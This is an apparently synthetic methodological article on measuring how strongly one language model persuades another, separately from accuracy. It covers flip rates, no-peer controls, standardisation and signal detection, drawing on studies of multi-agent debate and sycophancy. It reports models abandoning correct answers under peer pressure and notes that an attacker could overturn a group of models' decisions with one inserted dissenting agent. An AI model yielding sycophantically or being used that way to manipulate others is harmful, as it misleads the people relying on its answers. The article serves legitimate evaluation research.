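# Measuring how far one language model persuades another, separately from how often it is right

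## What is measured when one model persuades another, and how does accuracy distort it?

One language model persuades another when its message changes the other's answer. Developers now build systems in which several models read one another's output and settle on a joint answer. Researchers also set up such exchanges, either to have models correct one another's mistakes or to test how easily an argument can push a model off a correct answer. In both cases, they need to measure which model persuades which, and the common measures count changed answers or debates won. A model can score well on both measures simply because it is right more often than the other model.

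The speaker is the model that sends a message, and the receiver is the model that reads it and may change its answer in response.

### Three set-ups

In free discussion, each model first answers alone, then reads the other's answer and decides whether to keep its own. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested a minimal version of this in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. Two models label the same short text (as sarcastic or literal, for example) and explain their choices. If the labels differ, one model, the receiver, sees its own label and explanation alongside those of the other model, the speaker, and labels the text again. Persuasion is usually measured by the flip rate, the share of cases in which a receiver changes its answer after reading a message. For a finer measure, Laustsen and colleagues repeated each round ten times and recorded how far the receiver's probability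 of choosing the speaker's label moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pairings among the larger of their seven models scored above 0.5. They deliberately left the correct labels out of the score, so a receiver that drops an error counts the same as one that drops a correct answer.

In one-sided persuasion, one model, the speaker, argues for a claim, and the other, the receiver, only has to respond. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) let the pair talk for several turns and measured each model in both roles. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) used a single message, in which a model argued for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question that the receiver had just answered correctly. The measure is again a flip rate, often called a success rate, or a change in the receiver's reported belief.

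"Flip rate" can refer to different quantities. Nikeghbal and colleagues define it as the probability that the final answer is wrong given that the first was right, so it counts only harmful changes. Their rate ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across seven models. An ordinary flip rate also counts beneficial changes, from wrong to right. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user disputes their answers, criticizes the use of one flip rate per model because it counts a correction and a capitulation alike.

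In a judged debate, two models defend different answers and a judge, either a person or another model, picks one. Neither debater has to change its answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) traces the format to research on overseeing AI systems, where the exchange is supposed to reveal hidden contradictions to the judge. Persuasion is measured by the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Researchers comparing many debaters often convert wins and losses into ratings like those used in chess.

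Using a judge adds the judge's own biases to the measurement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), open-weight AI judges were far more accurate when the argument for the correct statement came first. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that taking turns favoured the debater who spoke second. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2025) chose free discussion over a judge partly because of such biases.

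### A worked example

In this example, two models answer questions with two options, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B 60%, and their errors are independent. A alone is right on 32% of questions (0.8 × 0.4) and B alone on 12% (0.2 × 0.6), so they disagree on 44%. The receiver yields to an argument for the right answer half the time and to an argument for the wrong answer a fifth of the time, whichever model is speaking.

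| Share of all questions | A speaks, B receives | B speaks, A receives |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker right, receiver wrong | 32% | 12% |
| Beneficial changes (half of these) | 16% | 6% |
| Speaker wrong, receiver right | 12% | 32% |
| Harmful changes (a fifth of these) | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| All changes | 18.4% | 12.4% |
| All changes, as a share of disagreements | 41.8% | 28.2% |

Models A and B argue equally well, but B switches to A's answer in 41.8% of their disagreements, while A switches to B's in 28.2%. These flip rates make A look about 1.5 times as persuasive as B. They differ because A is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, so B mostly reads arguments for correct answers and A mostly reads arguments for wrong ones.

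The size of the illusion follows from a short formula. Write b for the rate at which receivers yield to right arguments, h for the rate at which they yield to wrong ones, and D for the share of questions on which the models disagree. The gap between the two flip rates is then

(b − h) × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / D,

which here is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.44, or 13.6 percentage points. The formula does not need independent errors. If the two models tend to miss the same questions, D shrinks and the gap grows. In the extreme case, where A gets right everything that B gets right, A is correct in every disagreement and the flip rates come out at 50% and 20%. Accuracy can even hide an inferior speaker. Suppose A's arguments were weaker than B's on both counts, winning over the receiver 40% of the time when right and 15% when wrong. B would still yield to A in 33.2% of disagreements, five points more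 than A yields to B.

The size of the effect in practice depends on b − h, which measures how well receivers tell right arguments from wrong ones. The example's gap between a half and a fifth is generous. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let five copies of GPT-4o read one another's reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Agents that started wrong and had a correct peer available moved to the right answer 40.4% of the time, while agents that started right adopted a peer's wrong answer 32.1% of the time. (Both figures adjust for how many peers backed the agent's first answer.) Using those rates in the example reduces A's spurious lead to 3.8 points. People may tell right arguments from wrong ones even less well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence that a language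 model persuades people better when it argues for the truth. If some receivers yielded more readily to wrong arguments than to right ones, the effect would reverse and the more accurate model would look less persuasive.

Accuracy and persuasive skill are hard to separate in Vamosi's experiment, in which Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 discussed 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. Before discussion, Qwen3 was right 84% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 78%. DeepSeek-R1 gave way more readily, and Vamosi concluded that Qwen3 "seems better at both reasoning and persuasion". If their errors were independent, Qwen3 would be right in about 60% of their disagreements, which is enough on its own to skew the count of changed answers. But there was probably a real difference in skill as well, because 1,412 of DeepSeek-R1's 6,247 replies in debate ran to 100 characters or fewer, against 11 of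 5,986 for Qwen3. Some were a bare "yes" or "no", which is a poor argument whichever side is right. When Vamosi sorted the changes by correctness, Qwen3 held on to its right answers much better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Accuracy alone would not explain that difference, but Qwen3's fuller replies might, and so might a tendency in DeepSeek-R1 to yield easily to any opponent.

### What else a raw score mixes in

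A raw flip rate or win rate can reflect five things at once: the speaker's accuracy, how defensible the answer is, the receiver's susceptibility, the receiver's instability, and the speaker's skill.

An answer is defensible when it is easy to make a plausible case for it, whether or not it is right. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that receivers abandoned correct answers in 20.9% of challenges on elementary mathematics and in 80.8% on moral disputes. They suspect that a wrong sum is hard to argue for, whereas many positions in ethics or law can be supported with a decent argument. Flip rates were also higher in subjects where their models could more often produce an argument for a wrong option. A speaker whose answers happen to be more defensible will therefore score well without arguing any better than its rivals.

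Susceptibility is a receiver's general tendency to yield, whoever is speaking. When Nikeghbal and colleagues crossed speakers with receivers, the identity of the receiver explained 76.7% of the variance in flip rates and the identity of the speaker 12.0%. This is a problem for any contest between two models, because each model's score comes from the other's changes, so the two speakers never face the same receiver. If A and B are equally accurate and equally skilled at persuading, but B yields more easily, A will appear more persuasive.

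A low flip rate is poor evidence of resistance, too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a flip as happening when the push exceeds the first answer's lead over its rival, so a model may flip less only because it began with a larger lead. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that a mild opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points more effective on items where the model was close to undecided than on items where it was certain.

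Receivers also change their answers without any influence from another model. Hao and colleagues ran a no-peer control, a matched run in which the receiver answers again without seeing any other model's message. On questions that had divided the group, 37% of answers changed. A raw flip rate includes such changes even though the speaker didn't cause them.

The remaining component is skill, which is how strongly a speaker's arguments would pull any receiver toward any answer. Laustsen and colleagues found evidence that what a speaker writes matters. They swapped the contributions of Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b in the prompt, so that each model read its own label and explanation as if they came from the other. Both models still gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20b had written. But each label moved with its explanation, so the swap cannot separate the effect of a better argument from that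 of a more defensible label. The receiver also affects how much skill shows. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared three speakers of different capability. Against receivers with no opinion to defend, the speakers succeeded in 77% to 84% of conversations, and the gap between the strongest and the weakest roughly doubled in the harder cases.

When the experimenter tells the speaker what to argue, the score also depends on the speaker's willingness to argue it. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, instructed models to write in support of false claims. GPT-5.6-Sol instead corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. Of the paragraphs that did argue for the false claim, 91% succeeded, against a median of 63% across the models.

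### Why the parts need separating

Wynn and colleagues tested groups of small, older models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two Llama-3.1-8B agents and one weaker Mistral-7B agent scored 51.8% by voting on their first answers and 43.6% after discussion. The right fix depends on why the score fell. Removing the weak model would help if it did the damage by arguing glibly, but if the other two give way to any partner, a replacement that is sometimes wrong would do the same damage. Adding a more capable model does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents corrected their errors less often after reading the reasoning of gpt-5-mini (80%) than after reading that of the weaker gpt-4.1-mini (93%).

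Concern about manipulation is a stronger reason to separate persuasion from accuracy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing, and a raw persuasion score can lead such an assessment to flag the wrong model. In the worked example, A has the higher flip rate, but 87% of the changes it causes are corrections. B has the lower flip rate but talks its partner out of a right answer on 6.4% of all questions, compared with 2.4% for A. Laustsen and colleagues also warn, based on their results, that an attacker could overturn the decisions of a group of large models by inserting one dissenting agent that runs on a small model.

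Influence earned by being right is often desirable. A receiver that gives way because the speaker is right has used discussion as intended, and one that gives extra weight to a speaker with a good record is behaving sensibly. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) attached descriptions to a peer's message and found that a stated track record moved three models' preferences more than professional status did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. People need to see the record for themselves. When Jones and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. A measure that discarded influence earned by accuracy would rate a reliable adviser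 the same as a fluent one who is usually wrong. It is better to report that influence as a separate number, next to an estimate of how far the speaker moves receivers when accuracy gives it no advantage.

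## How many changes of answer does the other model cause?

Suppose a receiver answers N questions, reads a speaker's message about each one, and answers again. If aᵢ is its first answer to question i and a′ᵢ its second, the flip rate is

F = (number of questions on which a′ᵢ differs from aᵢ) / N.

Whether the message caused those changes depends on what the receiver would have answered without it. The no-peer control estimates this by showing the receiver the same question and its own first answer again, but no message. F₀ is the share of answers that change in this control.

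F₀ can be large. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that when Laban and colleagues challenged models with only "are you sure?", 46% of answers changed, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question hints that the answer is wrong, so some of those changes are responses to doubt. But edits that carry no hint also change answers. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues switched the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they merely reworded one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without the 14.1% for comparison, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

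Nikeghbal and colleagues measured flip rates from 17.5% to 97.3% without such a control. Instability could not plausibly explain most of the 80-point spread between models, but some of the 17.5% could be answers that would have changed anyway.

### Asking again, with and without peers

Hao and colleagues designed their experiment around the control. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered the same 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these lacked later data, which left 1,040 questions with five copies each, or 5,200 cases.

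Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer. In the first call, the agent saw the question, the options and its first answer, and was asked to reconsider. The second call added the other four agents' answers, and the third added their reasoning. The prompts never mentioned a majority or how reliable the other agents were.

On MMLU-Pro, agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they reconsidered alone, in 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and in 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. The solo rate is almost three-quarters of the rate in the last condition, which most resembles an ordinary discussion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rates were 39.2%, 46.5% and 51.1%.

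GPT-4o's 37% depends partly on the choice of questions, because it comes only from those that had divided the group. When copies of one model disagree, at least one must hold an answer that the model gives less often, and asking again tends to move that copy back towards the usual answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that when its experiments started a model from its own minority answer, the flip rate mostly measured a return to the model's normal distribution of answers.

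The wording of the request also affects how many answers change. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a fixed earlier answer to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, including those on which the agents agreed, and asked it either to "answer this question again" or to "reconsider". GPT-4o changed 8.8% of answers with the first wording and 16.7% with the second. All three conditions in the main experiment used "reconsider", so the effect of the wording should largely cancel out in comparisons between them. It may not cancel fully, because an agent asked to reconsider with no new information could take the request itself as a sign of error, whereas an agent that has just seen four other answers has something else to consider.

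How often the receiver changes its answer may also depend on what it sees of its own earlier work. Hao and colleagues showed each agent its previous answer but not its previous reasoning, even in the condition where it read the reasoning of four others. Leaving out the agent's own reasoning probably raised the solo rate. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models that saw only their own minority verdict on a moral question moved away from it at 53% of the rate expected if they had no record of it. When a written rationale was attached to the verdict, this fell to between 37% and 40%.

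Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On MMLU-Pro questions where five copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. A solo rate measured on another model, or on the same model under another prompt, therefore can't serve as a control.

### Subtracting rates and conditioning on stable cases

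The simplest correction is to subtract the solo flip rate, which leaves 9.9 percentage points due to the peers' answers and another 3.7 due to their reasoning. Hao and colleagues preferred a stricter count that excludes the 1,923 cases in which the agent had changed its answer alone. In 960 of the 3,277 remaining, stable cases (29.3%), the agent moved to one of its peers' answers after seeing them, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity.

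Part of the gap between 9.9 and 29.3 is a matter of denominators, since 960 is only 18.5% of all 5,200 cases. The rest comes from agents that changed alone but held firm with peers in view. Their number follows from the published counts:

| | Kept its answer after seeing peers' answers | Changed it after seeing peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its answer alone | 2,183 | 1,094 | 3,277 |
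| Changed its answer alone | 581 | 1,342 | 1,923 |
| Total | 2,764 | 2,436 | 5,200 |

Subtracting one total from the other gives 2,436 − 1,923 = 513 cases, or 9.9%. The two cells where the runs disagree give the same difference, 1,094 − 581. The strict measure does not subtract the 581. It starts with the 1,094 cases and excludes the 134 in which the agent moved to an answer that no peer had given, which leaves 960.

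The number of changes peers caused depends on why the 581 agents changed their answers only when alone. If they changed by chance, a similar number of the 1,094 that changed only with peers presumably did too, and subtracting 581 correctly leaves about 513 changes caused by peers. Alternatively, peers may have kept the 581 from changing, for example because most of the peers agreed with them. In that case peers prompted some changes and prevented others, which subtraction hides, and they could have caused as many as 1,094 changes. The estimate therefore ranges from 10% to 21% of all cases. Neither figure covers the 1,342 agents that changed in both runs, although peers may have determined which answer some of them moved to.

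The two methods can rank models in opposite orders. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtraction gives its peers an influence of minus 26 points. Yet it adopted a peer's answer in 169 of its 437 stable cases, a strict rate of 39%, which is higher than the 29% for GPT-4o or the 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers restrained a model that is very unstable when told to reconsider. That would explain the negative figure, and it is compatible with real conformity in the stable cases.

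Subtraction is better for measuring how many more answers change once models can read one another's messages. It cannot show how many receivers a message affected, because opposite effects cancel out. The strict measure comes closer to that count, but only if the cases it treats as stable really are stable.

### Is one stable re-ask enough?

Hao and colleagues counted a case as stable if the agent kept its answer in a single solo run. An agent that changes its answer half the time will pass that test half the time. It may then change its answer by chance in the next run, and that change will count as peer influence under the strict measure.

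The size of this error depends on how instability is spread over the cases. Let q be the probability that an agent changes its answer on any given re-ask, and suppose peers have no influence at all. The expected share of "stable" cases that change in the next run is then

average of q(1 − q) / average of (1 − q).

This is zero only if every q is 0 or 1, so that each agent always changes or never does. If half the agents never changed and the other half changed 74% of the time, the solo flip rate would be 37%, as it was for GPT-4o, and 15% of the agents that passed the test would still change in the next run. Requiring two stable solo runs would cut that to 5%. If all agents had the same 37% chance of changing, 37% of those that passed would change in the next run, the same share as without the test.

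When the peers are copies of the receiver, counting only changes that match a peer's answer does not filter out much of this noise. The peers' answers are samples of the answers the receiver tends to give, so a random change will often match one of them.

GPT-4o is unstable in this way even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Hao and colleagues found that three identical first-round calls on GPQA-Diamond disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons. In a more telling side experiment, they picked 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept an assigned correct answer both when alone and after seeing a peer's wrong answer. When they ran those cases again with fresh calls, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 45.5% of the time after seeing only that answer. Keeping the correct answer once was clearly a poor predictor of keeping it again, though chance doesn't explain all of the change because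 they had also altered the prompts and materials.

However, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 on GPQA-Diamond increased the solo flip rate from 39% to 47%, while the strict rate fell from 29% to 27%. If chance explained most of the strict rate, we would expect it to have risen too. Chance alone also doesn't explain why GPT-4o changed its answer more often with peers than without. Peer influence in this experiment is real, but the rate among truly stable agents is probably below 29.3%.

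The test also misses some influence, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, because it discards any agent that happened to change its answer alone, including agents that their peers would have swayed. Agents close to undecided are often the easiest to sway, so the discarded cases may be the ones with the most influence.

More solo runs help, though slowly. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* notes that even 21 identical answers in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a 13% chance of giving the other answer. By the same arithmetic, one stable re-ask is compatible with a 95% chance of changing. The study's main measure avoids the problem because it covers all the items, stable or not. The experimenters replay each conversation repeatedly with and without the one line that applies pressure, keep everything else identical, and average the difference in flip rates over the items:

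Δ = average over items of (flip rate with the line − flip rate without it).

Repeating each item lets the experimenter estimate the probability that its answer changes, and so see on which items a message raises that probability and on which it lowers it. An experimenter who can't do as many runs could run the solo control twice and apply the strict definition to the second run as though it contained peers. Any "conformity" found this way would be the noise floor.

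### Argument or mere exposure

Even a perfect no-peer control shows only that the message made a difference, not which part of it did. The message adds a lot of text to the receiver's input and shows that another model gave a different answer, and either of these could change the receiver's answer regardless of the argument.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested the effect of extra text on teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds of discussion. In one control, the agents revised their answers alone, and in the other they read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic word problems, teams of Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% when they revised alone, 31.3% after reading irrelevant reasoning, and 20.7% after reading relevant reasoning. More than half of the drop appeared with text that didn't argue for any answer to the question. Qwen2.5-7B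 showed no such drop, scoring 61.0% alone and 63.2% with the irrelevant text. These figures are accuracies rather than flip rates, and irrelevant reasoning can still contain useful arithmetic. But they show that, for at least some small models, a study that compares peer discussion only with asking the model again may count a large effect of irrelevant text as persuasion.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used a more closely matched control. The receiver read either its opponent's reply or a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length, then rated its agreement with its own earlier statement on a seven-point scale. After exchanges in which both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating was one step lower with the reply than with the filler in 46 of 55 cases. A second model, Inkling, rarely moved. A flip rate would have missed most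 of this, since models in these two-member debates switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns.

Hao and colleagues instead held a wrong answer fixed and varied what came with it. They used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o looked susceptible in them, told the receiver that its earlier answer was correct, and showed it a single peer's message. The table gives the share of receivers that adopted the wrong answer.

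| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a specific but mistaken argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text imitated reasoning without containing any, with remarks such as that the answer fits the overall direction of the question. Compared with a bare claim of correctness, it was more persuasive to GPT-4o, less persuasive to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and made almost no difference to Qwen3-Plus. The specific argument beat the generic text by 9 points for GPT-4o, 25 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18 for Qwen3-Plus. This is good evidence that content matters beyond exposure alone, but it is not conclusive, because the specific arguments were also about 100 tokens longer.

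Most of the effect on GPT-4o still came from exposure to the wrong answer. In another version of the experiment, with its own no-peer control, GPT-4o chose the designated wrong answer 8.2% of the time when nobody had mentioned it and 63.6% of the time when a peer merely stated it. Generic text raised that to 65.6%, and a specific argument raised it to 77.8%. The rates are high because the cases were selected for susceptibility, and in nearly half of them GPT-4o had not actually given the "earlier answer".

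Batra and colleagues studied when a receiver's answer changes. Three copies of one model discussed questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety. In a matched reflection run, each copy received the same prompts for the same number of rounds, but without the other copies' responses. For each response in which a copy had changed its answer, Batra and colleagues then went back to the point where the copy had read the prompt but written nothing, and forced it to choose an option.

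On Qwen3.5-9B, the forced choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of the changes made in discussion, compared with 22.3% of those made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. So in many cases a peer's message had settled the change before the receiver wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning that followed elaborated on the change more than it caused it. These percentages cover only answers that changed, so they can't be used to estimate how often peers change an answer.

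In one check on Qwen3.5-9B, inserting neutral filler before the forced choice left the gap between discussion and reflection intact at 47 points. In another, inserting reasoning about a different question shrank the gap to under 5 points, mainly because the reflection figure rose from around 22% to 48%, while the discussion figure fell to 53%. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning-like text in general does not preserve the effect, but the unrelated reasoning may simply have made the model abandon its old answer. On a question with two options, the only alternative is the answer the model later gave.

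The timing results do not separate the effect of a peer's argument from the effect of its answer, because the receiver had read both. To separate them, Batra and colleagues compared the full message with its final-answer line alone, the reasoning without that line, and no message. They measured the adoption margin instead of counting flips. The margin is log p(Y) − log p(X), where X is the receiver's previous answer and Y the peer's. On Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the full message by 1.95. These increases multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the receiver's previous one by 1.8, 3.7 and 7.0. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects on Qwen3.5-9B and 60% on Gemma-4-E4B.

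This seems to conflict with the flip rates from Hao and colleagues, in which peers' bare answers added 9.9 points and their reasoning only 3.7 more. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Hao and colleagues showed four peers' answers at once, so even a bare list revealed which answer had the most support, and their receivers worked through the problem again before answering. Batra and colleagues used at most two peers and measured the receiver's preference before it could reason. A peer's argument may sway a receiver strongly at first and less once the receiver has reasoned for itself, but neither experiment tests this.

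The 69% also does not isolate the effect of argument. The "reasoning only" message usually still contains the answer, because deleting the last line of a chain of reasoning rarely hides the conclusion. It is also far longer than the "answer only" message. Batra and colleagues did not vary whether the reasoning was sound in this test, so the result cannot show whether receivers respond only to good arguments or to anything that resembles one.

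Receivers respond to who is said to have written a text as well as to what it says. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that the peer's words appeared as the receiver's own previous opinion and the receiver's words as the peer's. The margin moved towards whichever text was labelled as the receiver's own, by 0.75 on Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 on Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the same text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. Changing the description of the peer's track record from poor to strong also moved the margin, by between 0.56 and 1.91, and describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public moved it by between 0.01 and 0.79.

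Nikeghbal and colleagues found the same preference in actual flips. Telling a model that it had written the opposing argument itself, in an earlier session, raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Comparisons like these don't need a separate no-peer run to show that the label has an effect, because both versions contain the same argument and the receiver's background instability affects both. Since a speaker's flip rate depends partly on how the experimenter introduces the speaker, two speakers are comparable only if their messages reach the receiver under the same label.

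## How can flip rates be compared between models of unequal accuracy?

Two speakers can get different flip rates from a receiver because one is right more often, even when both are presented under the same label and each has its own no-peer control. To correct for this, the experimenter sorts the disagreements by which model was right before the message arrived, then computes a separate rate for each kind of change.

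| Change | Cases in which it was possible |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong (harmful) | Receiver right, speaker wrong |
| Wrong to right (beneficial) | Receiver wrong, speaker right |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | Both wrong, with different answers |

The right-hand column gives the denominator for each rate. A speaker can correct a receiver only when the speaker is right and the receiver is wrong. Counting other cases in the denominator lowers the correction rate for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

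In the earlier example, A is right on 80% of two-option questions and B on 60%. Over 1,000 questions, the sorted rates are as follows.

| | A speaks, B receives | B speaks, A receives |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker right, receiver wrong | 160 of 320 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Speaker wrong, receiver right | 24 of 120 (20%) | 64 of 320 (20%) |
| Both rows weighted equally | 35% | 35% |

Sorting the cases by whether the persuader was right removes A's 13.6-point lead. The weaker version of A, which persuaded 40% of receivers when right and 15% when wrong, still had a higher raw flip rate than B, but its equally weighted rate is lower, at 27.5% compared with B's 35%.

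Equal weights are a natural choice when there are two options. If two models disagree, one of them must be right, so running each disagreement in both directions gives one case with a right speaker and one with a wrong speaker. But the choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. Suppose A persuades 60% of receivers when right and 15% when wrong, while B persuades 50% and 30%. With equal weights, B leads by 40% to 37.5%. If right speakers get 70% of the weight, A leads by 46.5% to 44%. A single average is therefore safe only when one speaker does at least as well as the other both when right and when wrong, and the two separate rates should be reported next to it.

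The no-peer control needs the same sorting, because models change wrong answers more often than right ones. Counts published by Hao and colleagues imply that, on questions that had divided the group, GPT-4o changed 45% of its wrong answers and 24% of its right ones when it reconsidered alone. A less accurate receiver will therefore tend to change more often even without a peer, and a raw comparison counts those changes as persuasion by its more accurate partner.

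### The cost in questions

Sorting the cases leaves one small group in each row. B is right and A is wrong on only 12% of questions, so B has few chances to argue for a right answer against a receiver that is wrong, and A has equally few chances to argue for a wrong answer against a receiver that is right.

Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of telling a flip rate of 20% from one of 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases needed in each group is

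n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)²,

or about 290. If only 12% of questions supply a case, 290 cases take some 2,400 questions. The other group fills up faster, and using all of its cases brings the total down to between 1,600 and 1,800. A raw flip rate, which uses every disagreement, would need only about 660 questions for the same precision, but it would be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

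Smaller differences take more cases to detect. Telling 20% from 25% takes almost four times as many. Collecting those cases also takes more questions when A and B tend to miss the same ones. If B alone is right on 5% of questions instead of 12%, collecting 290 cases takes 5,800 questions.

Adding agents to each question is a poor substitute for adding questions, because agents answering the same question face the same difficulties and see mostly the same peer answers. Hao and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions to compute their margins of error. Of the changes that they attributed to conformity and that altered correctness, 54.2% were beneficial, with a 95% interval of 50.5% to 57.9%. Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave different answers on only 141 of 4,900 questions, so the interval for that model, 37.7% to 63.4%, was too wide to show whether peers did more good than harm.

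### Who had a right answer to follow?

Working out which changes were possible takes more care in a group. Of the 960 agents that met Hao and colleagues' strict definition of conformity, 349 moved from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. A measure based on accuracy would miss the changes between wrong answers, which make up about a third of the cases of conformity.

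Among the agents that had kept their answers when alone, 1,466 had started right and 1,811 had started wrong. Of those that started right, 20.1% switched to a wrong answer (the harmful rate), and 19.3% of those that started wrong switched to the right one (the beneficial rate). However, 891 of the agents that started wrong had no correct peer. Of the 920 that had at least one, 37.9% switched to the right answer, nearly twice the harmful rate. The similar overall rates therefore don't show that GPT-4o followed its peers regardless of who was right.

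That comparison is unfair in the opposite direction. An agent is less likely to move if other agents share its answer, and right answers had more company. Three of the four peers agreed with 52% of the agents that started right, but with only 29% of the wrong agents in the comparison. Hao and colleagues corrected for this by standardisation. They computed both rates separately at each level of support, then averaged them using the same weights:

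standardised rate = Σ (weight of support level s × rate at level s).

The weight of a level is its share of all 2,386 agents in the two groups.

| Peers sharing the agent's first answer | Weight | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6% | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| Standardised | | 24.4% | 33.1% |

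After standardisation, the rate of harmful adoption was 8.75 percentage points lower than that of beneficial adoption, with a 95% interval of 4.27 to 13.44. The gap was almost 18 points before standardisation, so differences in support accounted for about half of it. When agents could also read their peers' reasoning, the standardised gap was similar, at 8.33 points.

The top row shows the opposite of the average. Agents with no supporters gave up right answers more often than they adopted right ones, and reasoning widened the gap, to 95.9% against 75.8%. The way the two rates count changes may partly explain this. A right agent adds to the harmful rate if it moves to any wrong answer among its peers' answers, but a wrong agent adds to the beneficial rate only if it moves to the one right answer. A wrong agent that follows a peer to another wrong answer counts as not corrected. On questions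 with up to ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, this makes the beneficial rate harder to raise.

In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues built the peer answers themselves. They took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. They then showed the agent four peer answers, all different from its own, and varied how many were correct.

| Correct peers | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
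|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

The step from no correct peers to one best isolates the effect of making the right answer available, because three peers gave the same wrong answer in both conditions and the fourth switched from a different wrong answer to the right one. That step added only 8.4 points. The later steps also reduced the number of peers giving the shared wrong answer, and the step that ended the wrong majority added 47 points. None of the peers gave reasons, so eloquence can't explain these increases.

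In a group, other models will usually agree more often with the more accurate model, because competent models tend to agree more on right answers than on wrong ones. This agreement can raise a model's beneficial flip rate even after the experimenter sorts the cases by correctness. Two models' flip rates are therefore comparable only across cases where their answers had equal support from other models.

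### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to yield

Beneficial and harmful rates reflect both how well a receiver tells right arguments from wrong ones and how ready it is to accept any argument. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception, separates these properties. It assumes that each argument makes an impression of some strength on the receiver, that right arguments make a stronger impression on average, and that the receiver yields whenever the impression passes a threshold. As before, b is the share of right arguments that the receiver accepts and h the share of wrong ones. Then

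d′ = z(b) − z(h)

c = −½ × [z(b) + z(h)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84.

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the receiver's average impression of right arguments and its average impression of wrong ones, in standard deviations. It is zero for a receiver that accepts both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive when the receiver tends not to yield and negative when it yields readily.

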